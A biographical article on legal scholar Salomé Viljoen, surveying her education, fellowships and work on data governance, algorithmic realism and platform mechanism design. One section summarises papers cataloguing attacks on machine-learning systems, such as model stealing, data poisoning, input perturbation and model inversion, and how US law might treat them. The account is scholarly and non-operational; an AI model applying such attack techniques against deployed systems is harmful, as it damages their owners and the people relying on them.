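# Salomé Viljoen's career in data and technology law

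## Education, law practice and the Harvard fellowship

Salomé Viljoen is an American legal scholar who studies how law shapes the collection, use and value of what she calls social data, meaning data about people, including their behaviour and their ties to others. She teaches at the University of Michigan Law School. The Knight First Amendment Institute, in its profile *Salomé Viljoen*, counts her among the leading scholars who study data and artificial intelligence through law and political economy. Her work bears on whether rules that protect people individually can govern an economy that uses data about one person to make predictions about many.

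Data governance law is the set of rules on how organisations may collect, process and use data about people. Viljoen comes to it from law and political economy (LPE), a movement in US legal scholarship that studies how law creates and distributes economic power. When she joined the Michigan Law faculty, she told the school that firms in many sectors now treat information as a valuable asset, and that law helps determine that asset's properties. An LPE scholar therefore examines the legal choices behind a company's data holdings and who gains or loses by them. The LPE Project's page *Salomé Viljoen* describes her research as a study of how the law of digital information produces inequality and how other legal rules might reduce it.

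Viljoen entered teaching through academic fellowships, the fixed-term research posts from which American law schools hire many of their professors. Full-time lawyers struggle to find time for scholarship, and *Fellowships and VAPs* (visiting assistant professorships, which are similar temporary jobs), Columbia Law School's guide for aspiring teachers, presents one- or two-year fellowships as a solution. They offer time to write, mentoring from senior faculty and sometimes a class to teach. Between 73 and 84 per cent of new law professors from 2013 to 2022 had held such a post, according to *So You Want to Be an Environmental Law Professor*, which analyses hiring data gathered each year by the law professor Sarah Lawsky. The data are incomplete because they include only hires reported to her. The same analysis found that, among new hires outside environmental law, 75 per cent had law degrees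 from fourteen highly ranked schools, including Harvard, 58 per cent had a further degree and 57 per cent had clerked for a judge. Viljoen had a Harvard law degree and a further degree, but her published profiles list no clerkship.

### Degrees and posts

The years of her degrees come from *Salome Viljoen*, her entry in Justia's directory of lawyers, which wrongly lists her bachelor's degree under Georgetown's law school. According to Georgetown Law, the degree is in political economy from Georgetown University. Columbia Law School's *Academic Fellows Alumni* gives the years of the Columbia fellowship. Some or all of the dates for her other posts are unclear from the sources, and the table marks them as unclear.

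| Dates | Degree or post | Institution | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | BA, political economy | Georgetown University | Justia |
| 2012 | MSc, economics (health and social policy) | London School of Economics | Justia |
| 2016 | JD, the standard US law degree | Harvard Law School | Justia |
| After 2016; years unclear | Associate | Fenwick and West | Follows the law degree and precedes the NYU post |
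| By October 2018; start and end unclear | Fellow, privacy and cybersecurity | Berkman Klein Center, Harvard | Her affiliation on papers of October 2018 and November 2019 |
| About 2019 to 2021; exact dates unclear | Joint postdoctoral fellow | NYU School of Law and Cornell Tech | Two years, immediately before Columbia |
| 2021 to 2023 | Academic Fellow | Columbia Law School | Columbia Law School |
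| About 2023; start unclear | Assistant professor | University of Michigan Law School | Follows Columbia; the announcement is undated |

### From economics to information law

Viljoen told Michigan Law that she first became interested in information law when she saw how it connected her master's degree in economics with her curiosity about social policy, consumer protection and economic justice. She was also intrigued by the technical methods scammers and predatory lenders use to find victims online, and she described privacy law as a field full of first principles and pressing issues.

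The influence of economics is clear in *Legal scholar Salome Viljoen on using data to create the positive conditions of freedom*, an interview Viljoen gave to Yancey Strickler while she was a postdoctoral fellow. She said that companies watch her online to build models of behaviour, rather than to put "Salome data" in "a Salome folder". The models sort people into groups (her examples were millennials, women and cat lovers) and use the traits that members share to predict what each of them will do. The law, as she described it, still treats each person as an individual with a private sphere to protect.

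At Harvard she worked as a student attorney in the Predatory Lending and Consumer Protection Unit of the law school's Legal Services Center. She did research on international monetary policy for Professor Christine Desan and on feminist legal theory for Professor Janet Halley. She also helped found a student collective on feminist legal theory and was editor in chief of *Unbound: Harvard Journal of the Legal Left*. She later mentioned predatory lending when describing her interests to Michigan Law, but she did not say there that her clinic work had prompted those interests.

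After Harvard, she represented technology companies as an associate at Fenwick and West. Georgetown Law describes her work there as a broad range of technology law and corporate matters. She does not mention the firm in her remarks to Michigan Law, so it is unclear whether practice turned her towards or against the industry. Rebecca Hamilton, a law professor at American University, chose Viljoen as the emerging scholar for a round table in April 2022. Introducing her in *Seventh Annual Detlev F. Vagts Roundtable on Transnational Law*, Hamilton (2022) said that a description of the late Professor Vagts as a "formidable generalist" had guided the choice, and noted that Viljoen had published in computational biology and chemistry as well as in law.

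### Law and attacks on machine learning

The earliest publication listed on the Berkman Klein Center's page about Viljoen dates from October 2018. It came out of a collaboration between Microsoft and researchers at the Center, which studies the internet and society at Harvard. In *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*, Kumar, Albert and colleagues (2018) considered how society should expect the law to respond when someone deliberately makes machine-learning software fail. Such software learns patterns from example data instead of following rules written by a programmer, and computer scientists had already shown many ways to attack it. Viljoen's co-authors were Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Microsoft, Kendra Albert of Harvard Law School and David O'Brien of the Berkman Klein Center. Judges had rarely ruled on such attacks, so the four took scenarios from the technical literature and worked out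 how existing US law might apply to each. They wrote for machine-learning researchers with no legal training.

In 2016 researchers showed that an outsider could rebuild a commercial model by sending it queries and studying the answers, a technique known as model stealing. BigML, one of the affected companies, responded that intellectual property law was still an important deterrent because stealing software violates it. Kumar and colleagues objected that the company had assumed this without proof, which shows why they thought their own legal analysis was worth doing. That analysis suggests that BigML was probably wrong about copyright.

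They began with the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking statute, which dates from 1984. It prohibits entering a computer without authorisation, exceeding authorised access and causing damage without authorisation. Intercepting a model while a customer is downloading it and altering it fits that description well. Poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, fits less neatly. In one experiment the paper cites, poisoned medical data changed the doses of a tenth of the patients by 359 per cent. Prosecutors could argue that the false records were a form of code and that sending them damaged the system. But some systems learn from whatever the public sends them, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did on Twitter. The authors left open when an innocuous message to such a system becomes malicious and at what point the system is "damaged".

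The statute must be read even more broadly to cover perturbation, where the attacker leaves the model alone and alters only its input. A doctored cheque that a bank's software reads as a larger sum could count as transmitted code that causes damage, and so could a sticker on a stop sign that misleads a self-driving car. Terms of service may fill some of the gaps, because some courts had treated a breach of them as exceeding authorised access, though the authors warned that this was controversial. They concluded that the Act plausibly covers some of these attacks if courts read its words in certain ways, noting that courts had struggled with similar cases before.

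Copyright offers less protection because it covers the particular expression of a program's code but not its function, so a rebuilt model that does the same job with different code is unlikely to infringe. It is also limited against model inversion, in which an attacker recovers some of the private data behind a model, because US copyright does not protect facts, however costly they were to gather. It may protect the way someone has arranged them, but a reconstruction is often approximate and would seldom reproduce the arrangement. Owners of images or recordings have a stronger claim. Trade secret law might help a company that had taken reasonable precautions. A contract might forbid users to copy the model, but it binds only those users and may not help once one of them has published the copy, which is the widest gap the paper identifies.

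The authors then turned to tort law, which decides who must pay for an injury, and imagined a consumer drone that crashes because an attacker has fooled its image recognition. Courts have generally not held software vendors liable for conventional attacks on their products. A court would need a standard of responsible practice to find a drone maker negligent, and the industry had none. Responsibility also spreads along the supply chain, because the maker may have taken a model from academic researchers, converted it to run on other software and placed it on a commercial cloud service. The authors thought nobody would know who was liable until such a case came to trial.

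The paper ends by asking researchers for common benchmarks for attacks and defences, which would help courts develop a standard of care, and for systems that keep useful logs, which would help investigators trace an attacker. The last request concerns civil liberties, since an attack is not always wrong. An oppressive government might look for hidden weaknesses in consumer products to identify dissidents, while a dissident might use the same kind of trick to escape facial recognition. Privacy enters the paper at this point. The copyright analysis covers what the owner of a dataset could recover from an attacker, but not what the people described in the data could claim, which is much closer to the subject of Viljoen's later articles.

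A sequel, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), followed in November 2019, with Jeffrey Snover of Microsoft as a fifth author. More than 200 papers on attacks had appeared in two years, but engineers, lawyers and policymakers had no shared vocabulary for them. The paper was meant to supply one by cataloguing deliberate and accidental failures together. It lists eleven intentional failures, in which an adversary tries to extract private data, steal the algorithm or make the system misclassify something, and six unintentional ones, in which the system produces a result that is formally correct but completely unsafe.

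One unintentional failure is the side effect. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. Another is distributional shift, in which a system meets conditions that differ from its training. In the paper's example, software agents that had learned to avoid lava in a simulation failed once researchers moved the lava slightly. The paper also lists incomplete testing. Engineers may worry about an attacker tampering with a stop sign and forget that the wind can knock it down.

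The catalogue's most useful column for lawyers records whether the attacker violates the traditional technological notion of access or authorisation. In seven of the eleven intentional failures, including model stealing and poisoning, the attacker does not, because sending queries or data as a legitimate user would requires no special privileges. Most of the other four involve a trusted party, such as a model's supplier, abusing its position. Anti-hacking law relies heavily on the idea of unauthorised access, so these seven failures explain much of the uncertainty in the 2018 paper. The statute could still cover them because it also prohibits damage. Developers and lawyers who tried an early version of the catalogue tended to translate the new failures into familiar ones such as data theft.

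The authors say Microsoft used the classification to change its software development process and published it in its online documentation. *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) cited that documentation for its categories of attack. Kumar and Albert continued with new collaborators and without Viljoen. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) examined the legal dangers facing researchers who study these attacks.

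### Privacy work at the Berkman Klein Center

Viljoen's fellowship covered more than security. The Berkman Klein Center and KCRW, a California radio station, both describe her as a fellow in the Center's Privacy Initiatives project. The Center's page about her also lists articles from 2019 on the ethics of content moderation, digital tools for trade unions, and the gap between what people think their data is worth and what industry pays for it.

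The page also links her, through a news story, to the AGTech Forum, a series of meetings for the staff of state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the American states. It does not describe her part in the series. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *AGTech Forum*, Christopher Bavitz, a clinical professor at Harvard Law School, led the forum with advice from James Tierney, a former attorney general of Maine, and Travis LeBlanc, a former enforcement chief at the Federal Communications Commission. Outside a few sectors, privacy in the United States is mainly a matter of state law, and a state attorney general may be the first official to decide whether a new business model violates that law. Yet these offices generally lack the tools of a federal agency, which can propose a rule and invite public comment before adopting it.

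The meetings began in the autumn of 2017 and took place twice a year. Officials from 23 offices attended the February and March 2019 meeting, Harvard Law School's *The Law and the Digital World* reported, and by then 36 attorneys general had sent lawyers to at least one of four meetings. Two of the four covered privacy and cybersecurity, and two covered artificial intelligence. Sara Cable, who directed data privacy and security for the attorney general of Massachusetts, said that without such meetings, officials could sometimes learn how a technology worked only by using investigative powers against the company that made it, and the dispute could affect the answers.

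A 2019 panel discussed how to measure the harm from a data breach. Stolen personal information can lead to identity theft or extortion, but a state will find it hard to prove that a particular breach cost a particular person money. Bavitz compared the problem to pollution cases, in which courts have found ways to compensate people for harm that has not yet appeared.

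## Joint work at NYU and Cornell Tech

Viljoen's next post spanned two research centres in New York City. The Information Law Institute at NYU School of Law studies privacy, automated decisions and the ethics of data. The Digital Life Initiative opened in 2017 at Cornell Tech, Cornell University's campus on Roosevelt Island, to study the social tensions that digital technologies create. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum is a former director of the NYU institute and was running the Cornell Tech initiative while Viljoen was there. The Information Law Institute's *People* page lists Viljoen as a fellow from 2019 to 2021.

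The centres also advertised separate fellowships in neighbouring years, which give a rough idea of what the joint post involved. The Information Law Institute (2018) offered a one-year fellowship, renewable for a second year, to people with a law degree or a doctorate. Its fellows did their own research, joined faculty projects and attended a weekly privacy research group. In its *Postdoctoral Fellow* notice, the Digital Life Initiative invited applications from computer scientists, philosophers and media scholars as well as lawyers, and expected fellows to help run workshops and seminars. Teaching was optional in both fellowships.

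Viljoen drafted her relational theory of data governance during these years, but much of her other work was joint. One co-author was Sebastian Benthall, a researcher at NYU's Information Law Institute who applies computational economics to data protection. Their 2021 article, listed on the institute's *Privacy and Data Collection* page as "Data Market Discipline", drew on financial regulation for ideas about governing data.

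### What computer science could learn from legal history

Ben Green was finishing a doctorate in applied mathematics at Harvard when he and Viljoen wrote *Algorithmic Realism*. In a later talk with the same title, Green also mentions training in the social study of science and about a year as a data scientist for the City of Boston. In the paper, Green and Viljoen (2020) asked why computer scientists who want to improve society so often build systems that harm people. They argued that the fault lies in the discipline's way of reasoning and not just in careless use of it, and they used American law as an example of a profession that had changed its reasoning. They presented the paper in Barcelona in January 2020, at the Association for Computing Machinery's conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

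From about 1860 to the First World War, American judges and scholars treated law as a science. In theory, judges deduced the answer to each case from a few general principles, without considering the social result. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court reasoned from the freedom to make contracts and struck down a limit on employees' working hours. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes objected in his dissent that "General propositions do not decide concrete cases." The legal realists, who took up this criticism, argued that "liberty" could support several equally plausible rulings, so a judge who claimed to deduce one was choosing it. The economist and lawyer Robert Hale added that factory workers already faced heavy coercion from their employers, so a court that refused to interfere was also distributing freedom and coercion.

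Legal realism changed how lawyers argue. A strict rule might deny compensation to anyone injured while trespassing. A realist would ask what the rule does in practice, and might make an exception for a child lured onto the land by something dangerous but attractive. Formal reasoning survived, and Green and Viljoen note that it has become more influential again in recent decades. But law students now learn to argue about the effects of a decision, and Green and Viljoen count law and political economy, Viljoen's own school, among the schools that grew out of realism.

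Green and Viljoen call the corresponding habit in computer science algorithmic formalism. A programmer has to state a problem's inputs, outputs and goal in mathematical terms before a computer can solve it. They accept this but object when people apply the method in courts, schools and police departments without noticing what it leaves out.

Formalism leaves out politics, among other things. Engineers who try only to be neutral tend to adopt whatever values already prevail. Predictive policing software relies on the usual definitions of crime, which the authors trace to a history of racism and class prejudice, and its output then looks objective. Formalism also considers only what the mathematics can express, a limit the authors call internalism. They cite researchers who treated the prevalence of reoffending as a constraint outside their control. This is reasonable for making a forecast,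 but it hides the options of lowering the rate or abolishing pretrial detention. Traffic models have failed for a similar reason. Planners assumed that wider roads would reduce congestion, but drivers responded to the extra space by driving more.

The last limit is universalism, the belief that algorithms suit every problem. It favours efficiency over other values, though a city employee who seems to waste a few minutes chatting with residents may be earning the trust that public services depend on.

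Computer scientists usually respond to such criticism by adding the missing concern as another variable. Green and Viljoen think this cannot work, and their main example is algorithmic fairness, the effort to define fairness mathematically and build it into software. When researchers found that face and gender recognition systems were less accurate for dark-skinned women than for light-skinned men, the main response was to try to make the systems less biased. One such effort targeted homeless people of colour to photograph their faces. Equal accuracy does not prevent harmful surveillance, and Green and Viljoen warn that it may make the technology look legitimate.

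A realist, in their sense, would ask what social outcome a project should produce and then whether an algorithm would help achieve it. One of the two (presumably Green, given the Boston job) had worked with a city's emergency medical service, which wanted data analysis to shorten ambulance response times. The formalist solution would have been software to optimise ambulance dispatch. But the incident data showed that crews were spending much of their time on people struggling with homelessness, mental illness or addiction, who needed social services more than acute medical care. The department created a unit of emergency medical technicians who travelled by bicycle or car and were specially trained to connect people to those services. Data analysis determined where and when the unit worked, but nobody deployed an algorithm.

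Green and Viljoen give no response times from before and after the change, so the case supports their point about diagnosis better than any claim about results. The change also required a department willing to accept a new staffing plan from someone it had asked for analysis. The comparison with law is weakest here, because judges have the authority to decide a case and must defend the decision in public, whereas a computer scientist usually has an employer or client who can ignore the advice. Green and Viljoen accept part of this, saying that realism may do little about algorithms that serve discriminatory policies, authoritarian governments or exploitative business models, and that it does not determine which vision of a good society to pursue. Green later returned to the subject in a book, also called *Algorithmic Realism*.

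### The limits of asking for more law

In an article she wrote alone for a special issue that Green edited, Viljoen examined the hope that legislation could restrain an exploitative business if better habits among engineers could not. *Technology Ethics in Action* (Green, McNealy and colleagues, 2021) collects work by regulars at a weekly working group on ethical technology at the Berkman Klein Center, so it belongs partly to her Harvard years. Green's introduction describes how companies had responded to public anger, the "techlash", with ethical principles and advisory boards. Critics called this ethics-washing, a way to defuse complaints and resist regulation without changing anything important, and many of them wanted law instead.

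*The Promise and Limits of Lawfulness* (Viljoen, 2021) questioned whether the "lawfulness response" was as different from the "ethics response" as these critics supposed. Viljoen made the case more informally in *Ferment is Abroad*, a post on the LPE Project's blog. The post starts from a remark by David Scalzo, an early investor in the facial recognition company Clearview AI, that the law cannot ban technology even if the result is a dystopia. She saw a more polite version of the same view in Facebook's advertisements calling for platform regulation and in advertising-technology firms' lobbying for a federal privacy law. By asking for mild rules early, companies can head off stricter ones and burden smaller competitors.

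In her account, a new law prohibits certain practices, and the company attributes them to a few bad actors. Reform then focuses on those practices, which may have little to do with how the company makes its money. Whatever remains is lawful by definition, so the company can present its core business as legitimate and beyond democratic control.

Viljoen also argues that legal institutions helped create the industry in its present form, so she rejects the view that it is lawless and needs to be brought under law. For her, the useful question is which legal arrangements to change, and her options include bans on particular technologies and business models. Her argument is persuasive about motives, but a company's support for a rule is poor evidence that the rule is weak. She cites Amazon's advertisements in favour of a higher minimum wage, but such an increase would raise workers' pay regardless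 of who advertised it. Her argument does establish that we can learn little from the existence of a new law until we know which practices it leaves alone.

### Platforms as designers of markets

In *Design Choices*, Viljoen examined such a core business in detail with Jake Goldenfein, a legal scholar at the University of Melbourne, and Lee McGuigan, a journalism and media scholar at the University of North Carolina. They thanked colleagues at both the NYU and Cornell Tech centres, although Viljoen had moved to Columbia by the time *Big Data & Society* published the article in August 2021. They presented it to the Association of Internet Researchers that October.

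Their subject is mechanism design, a branch of economics. A mechanism designer chooses a result and then looks for rules under which self-interested people will produce it, even though the designer does not know what each of them wants.

An auction is the standard example. Suppose three advertisers are bidding for one slot to show an advertisement to one person, and the slot is worth $5 to the first, $3 to the second and $1 to the third. The seller does not know these figures. In the sealed-bid auction that the economist William Vickrey analysed, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If everyone bids what the slot is worth to them, the first advertiser wins and pays $3. It would still pay $3 if it bid $4, and it would lose a slot worth having if it bid $2. The second advertiser could win by bidding $6, but would then pay $5 for something worth $3. Each advertiser therefore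 does best by bidding honestly, and the slot goes to the one who values it most.

A search page has several places for advertisements, which complicates the auction. Economists extended Vickrey's idea in the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, where each winner pays for the loss its presence causes the other bidders. Google's search advertising instead used the simpler generalised second-price auction, in which each advertiser pays the minimum needed to keep its rank.

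The difference affects whether bidders gain by lying. Suppose the figures above are values per click, the top place on the page gets 100 clicks and the lower place gets 90, ignoring the quality scores that Google also applies. Under Google's format, if the first advertiser bids honestly, it wins the top place at $3 a click and gains $200. If it bids $2 instead, it drops to the lower place, pays $1 a click and gains $360, so it has a reason to lie. Under VCG, it would pay $120 in total for the top place, which is what its presence costs the other two, and gain $380. In the lower place it would pay $90 and gain $360, so honesty is again the better choice.

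Google's format therefore lacks a property that economists had used to justify such auctions. Viljoen and colleagues acknowledge that it was easier to explain to advertisers and improved on earlier search auctions, in which winners paid what they bid and firms wasted money on robots to keep adjusting their bids.

Their larger complaint is about what a platform learns by running the same kind of auction billions of times. A seller may set a reserve price, the lowest it will accept. In the single-advertisement example, a reserve of $4.50 would make the first advertiser pay $4.50 instead of $3. To choose that figure, the seller needs a good guess at what the first advertiser is willing to pay, which the theory assumes the designer doesn't know. They cite evidence that buyers in most of Google's search auctions paid the reserve price, and infer that the company had learned to set it between the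 two highest bids. They add that in display advertising, Google for years ran the dominant exchange, acted for both buyers and sellers, and saw the bids before and after everyone else.

Ride-hailing companies apply similar methods to workers. A company that calls its drivers independent contractors cannot simply order them to a busy district, but it decides what information they have when they choose where to drive, and it can change the prices they see. The paper cites studies, including work by Aaron Shapiro, a fellow at the NYU institute in 2019 and 2020, which suggest that surge pricing may reflect a forecast meant to move drivers rather than a measurement of present demand.

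Viljoen and her colleagues reject the idea that mechanism design is neutral engineering. Its prestige comes from a theory in which a disinterested planner helps people with private knowledge reach a socially good result. On a platform, the planner is a company with its own interest in the outcome. It collects data to infer what people would otherwise keep private, and adjusts the rules until their behaviour suits it. Viljoen and her colleagues doubt that these companies corrupted a pure science, since the field already had an experimental tradition that focused less on rational choice than on finding whichever rules worked. They also cite historians' account of the US government's 1994 auction of radio spectrum licences, in which telecommunications companies lobbied for designs that favoured them.

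An economist could reply that maximising the seller's revenue has long been a respectable aim in auction theory. Viljoen and her co-authors list revenue among the goals a designer may choose, so the mathematics alone does not show that the platforms did wrong. Their criticism is stronger against the public justification, which relies on the appeal of designs that serve everyone. The advertising case has a narrower limit, because the bidders are companies. The overcharging it describes falls first on advertisers, and the person who sees the advertisement enters the auction only as a profile.

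### Profiles and the people in them

Viljoen had already worked on how profiling affects the person profiled. She co-wrote *The chilling effects of algorithmic profiling* (Büchi, Fosch Villaronga et al., 2020), which reviewed research on whether people hold back from lawful activities when they think someone is watching. Her five co-authors were Moritz Büchi, who studies communication at the University of Zurich, Eduard Fosch-Villaronga, Christoph Lutz, Aurelia Tamò-Larrieux and Shruthi Velidi. The record of their 2019 draft, *Chilling Effects of Profiling Activities*, lists the four besides Büchi at Leiden University, BI Norwegian Business School and the University of Lausanne.

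Research on chilling effects had dealt mainly with surveillance by governments and by other people. The six authors argued that corporate profiling resembles such surveillance and is entangled with it. Companies infer facts that users never disclosed and increasingly act on them automatically. The authors found that European law had a clear framework for profiling, while the United States relied on a patchwork of state laws and sector-specific rules. American anti-discrimination statutes address profiling that treats some groups worse than others, but few policies anywhere addressed harms to everybody, such as a general reluctance to speak or search freely. The authors argued that corporate profiling could chill behaviour but did not measure how much it does, and they ended the article with propositions for other researchers to test.

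By the summer of 2021, Viljoen was arguing for a change in who controls data. In *Everyone should decide how their digital data are used*, published in *Nature*, Sadowski, Viljoen and Whittaker (2021) wrote that smartphones, sensors and shopping habits reveal a great deal about society, yet too few people have a say in how organisations create and use the resulting data. Jathan Sadowski is a social scientist, and *Design Choices* had cited his work on the economic pressure to keep collecting data. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee, had co-founded the AI Now Institute, an NYU centre that researches the social effects of artificial intelligence.

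They proposed greater public and collective control over social data that companies hold. Michigan Law describes the piece as an argument about what such control would mean for computational social science, the study of society through large digital datasets. This matters to researchers in the field because a company that owns the data can decide which questions they can study. As an example of the benefits, Viljoen told the school that data companies already collect could help the public understand the behaviour behind carbon emissions.

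Collective control is harder to arrange than individual consent. Someone has to speak for the collective, and the people in a dataset may disagree with one another and with the scientists who want to use it. A public with a real say might refuse a worthwhile study. Companies would probably resist by claiming trade secrets. Public custody is also risky because the state could more easily obtain records that companies now hold for advertising.

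## The relational theory article and the Columbia fellowship

The *Nature* proposal for collective control was based on a theory that Viljoen had been developing since at least 2018, when she presented an early version at Indiana University's Ostrom Workshop. The *Yale Law Journal* published it as *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (Viljoen, 2021) in the year she moved to Columbia Law School. She argues that if companies predict what each of us will do from the behaviour of similar people, rights over our own data, however strong, leave much of the problem unsolved.

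### From essay to article

In October 2020 the magazine *Phenomenal World* published her essay *Data as Property?*. (The magazine's website shows the name Sam Lucente above the text, but Viljoen's later article cites the essay as her own.) She criticised two popular plans for reforming data governance law, one that would give people property in their data or wages for it, and another that would protect data as part of the person. She proposed to treat data as a collective resource under democratic control. She saw data's unsettled legal status as an opportunity. Labour law leaves workers weak and financial regulation is undemocratic, so she saw no reason to regulate data under either while lawmakers could still design something better.

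She objected to paying people for their data partly because data sales create "privacy externalities", harms to people outside the sale about whom the buyer can now draw inferences. A month later, in the November 2020 draft of "Democratic Data", which Ari Waldman reviewed for Jotwell, she developed this idea by distinguishing two kinds of data relation. Vertical relations are between a person and the organisation that collects data about them. Horizontal relations are between people who share a trait, when somebody uses data about one of them to infer or decide something about another.

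By the time the article was published, Viljoen thought "externality" was an accurate description but a poor explanation. A factory owner who could simply make pollution disappear would probably do so, but a company that trades in predictions wants to keep what one person's data reveals about others because it makes money from that information.

The article changed less before publication than its new title suggests. The April 2021 version of Viljoen's *Democratic Data* already has the same four parts and two main hypotheticals. In the April abstract, she wrote that datafication, the turning of people's lives into data that companies can sell, is wrong "not (only)" because it erodes a person's capacity to form a self "but also" because it produces unjust social relations. In the published abstract, "but also" became "but instead". The body of the published article is milder and gives inequality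 the same weight as the loss of autonomy.

The title no longer includes the word "democratic", but Viljoen still calls her alternative "data as a democratic medium". She credits the phrase to "Money as a Democratic Medium", a 2018 Harvard conference held by Christine Desan, a professor she had done research for as a student.

### Adam's tattoo and Ben's detention

A company can sell data, use it to improve a service, or use it to predict and change behaviour. Viljoen argues that predicting and changing behaviour brings in by far the most money, mainly through advertising, which supplied $134.81 billion of Google's $160.74 billion revenue in 2019. One person's record is worth almost nothing to such a business, but a very large set of records is worth a great deal because a model trained on it also works on people who never dealt with the company. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy,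 collected data directly from the 270,000 people who had downloaded an app, and through them obtained the profiles of about 87 million Facebook users.

Viljoen bases her main illustration on a real trial of tattoo recognition technology. In 2018 privacy activists reported that the FBI had given nineteen companies and academic groups access to thousands of tattoo images, taken from prisoners and people under arrest, to develop the software. Viljoen imagines a firm called TattooView AI, whose software the police use to determine whether a tattoo signals gang membership. Prison staff photograph Adam's tattoo, and the police later detain Ben, who has the same one. In this version, a right to refuse would protect both men, because Adam would probably use it and the police would then have no image to match against Ben's tattoo.

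She then changes the facts. TattooView AI buys a social network for tattoo enthusiasts, where Adam, who regrets his time in a gang, has posted a photograph of his tattoo and labelled it as a gang tattoo, hoping to help identify other members. Nobody coerced him, and he approves of what the company does with the picture. Ben is in the same trouble as before, because his interest is in whether anyone may use tattoo images to classify people like him, not in whose photograph trained the software. Reforming the vertical relation can only improve the bargain between Adam and TattooView AI, which does not help Ben.

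A rule against detaining people over their tattoos would give Ben the protection from the police that a criminal lawyer might say he needs. But such a rule covers only one use of the inference, so TattooView AI could still sell it to an employer.

Viljoen calls this kind of damage social informational harm, meaning harm that other people may suffer when someone collects or uses data about a data subject. Some people are more exposed to it than others. In another of her examples, Alice installs an Amazon Ring doorbell camera and shares its alerts through an app that works with the local police. The camera films her neighbours Beatrice, who is white, and Cara, who is Black. Both may be a little safer for it, but Cara faces a greater risk that an alert will lead to violence against her. An economist could count both women as third parties to Alice's purchase but would miss that Alice's relation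 with Cara may reproduce racism.

The pattern in Viljoen's hypothetical also appears in a real case. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) bought access to location data that games and weather apps had gathered from millions of phones, and used it to find suspected undocumented immigrants. The phone owners gave up their data on much the same terms, but only some had reason to fear detention.

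Scholars had already written a good deal about the social side of privacy. Priscilla Regan argued that democracy depends on privacy, and Helen Nissenbaum argued that social norms determine which flows of information are appropriate. Viljoen builds on their work but thinks such accounts still define the wrong as damage to the individual's ability to think and choose. She wants the law to treat inequality as a harm in itself.

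### Paying people or protecting them

The reformers Viljoen calls propertarian want people to own their data or earn wages from it. The economist Glen Weyl and the legal scholar Eric Posner have proposed a labour market for data, and the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang started a project to make companies such as Facebook pay users a "data dividend". Supporters expect such schemes to give people control over their data, price it efficiently and distribute the wealth from it more widely.

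Viljoen doubts that administering so many tiny payments would be a serious obstacle, because online advertising auctions already manage billions of transactions. She worries more about bargaining power, because a few large buyers would face hundreds of millions of sellers, each with almost nothing of value to withhold. In *Data as Property?* she adds that data collection is designed to be painless, so it is unlikely to provoke the anger that helped workers organise.

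Paying people for their data could also make privacy worse, because it gives everyone a reason to disclose more, especially those who most need the money. Sellers cannot judge the risk, since it grows as companies combine data and find new uses for it. People who tagged their friends in photographs in 2009 could not have known that firms would later use the pictures to build facial recognition for the police.

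A union of data sellers might solve the bargaining problem, but even if TattooView AI paid Adam a fair price, the police would still detain Ben, and the payment might make the arrangement look more respectable. Viljoen notes that ICE strengthened its legal position by buying its location data from a broker, as any customer could. If it had demanded the data from phone carriers, it might have needed a warrant under the Supreme Court's 2018 decision in *Carpenter v. United States*.

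Dignitarian reformers refuse to put a price on data. They regard it as an extension of the self and want rights that nobody can sign away, much as the European Union treats data protection as a fundamental right. Viljoen treats Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, as a leading voice of this school. Zuboff argues that companies injure us by invading our inner lives for profit, whatever they do with the results.

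Such rights would let Adam object when the police use his own picture against him, but they give Ben no say over Adam's picture. Both men have the same interest in not being detained because of a tattoo, and Viljoen calls it arbitrary to protect one and not the other. She makes the same point with Amy, who is in the first three months of pregnancy and uses a fertility app. The law could forbid her employer to obtain the app's data. The employer could still discover her secret by hiring a firm that, without using her record, compares her with women known to be pregnant and reports a 95 per cent chance that she is too.

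Each school also leaves the other's complaint unanswered. Propertarians want people to be able to sell data about themselves, so they must accept the exposure that dignitarians find degrading. Dignitarians cannot redistribute the profits from data, because sharing them would mean taking part in the trade they object to.

Viljoen's criticism fits the individual rights in Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) better than it fits the regulation as a whole. The GDPR also imposes duties on companies that apply whatever the user chooses, and consent is only one of the six lawful bases it accepts for processing data. Viljoen acknowledges this, mostly in her footnotes, and reports that scholars disagree about whether the duties do enough. Her criticism fits the American bills of the period best, because most of them, according to Waldman in Jotwell, combined individual rights with companies'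 internal compliance.

### Watercorp and Waterorg

So far, Viljoen has shown only that individual rights miss something. To say what should replace them, she needs a way to tell good data collection from bad that doesn't depend on asking each person. She develops one using the example of two imaginary water suppliers.

Watercorp records every time someone in a household uses water, whether to fill a kettle, water the herbs or brush their teeth. Its database soon contains a detailed record of the family's habits. The company might use it to help people save water. It might also charge more at peak hours, steer customers towards a client's bottled drinks, sell its findings to insurers and employers, or test which tactics make people pay their bills.

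Waterorg is the public water authority of a drought-prone municipality, and it gathers the same data in the same detail. It wants to reduce consumption and plan how to share water fairly as droughts get worse. The danger of shortages is greatest in the driest and poorest districts, where more residents belong to minorities. A handful of citizens object that the authority is watching them in their homes against their will and without payment, and that its policies will almost certainly leave them with less water.

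If we judged the two suppliers by individual rights, we would ask whether each household agreed, could opt out, and received a fair price, and whether the collector used its data against its interests. These questions don't capture the difference between the suppliers. Watercorp would pass if it obtained meaningful consent and respected the household's rights, or paid properly, while Waterorg would fail if it made participation compulsory. Objectors could then withdraw or demand compensation, as if the authority had taken their property.

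Yet the objectors would not get what they want by withholding their data. If one of them, whom Viljoen names Cate, does so, Waterorg can estimate her consumption from households of the same size in the same neighbourhood, and the restrictions will still apply to her. She objects to a policy built on everybody's data, so she needs a say in that policy. If many households follow her example, the estimates get worse and the authority plans badly for the whole municipality, with the worst results in the districts that run dry first. Residents of those districts therefore also have an interest in Cate's data, which a system of individual consent does not take into account.

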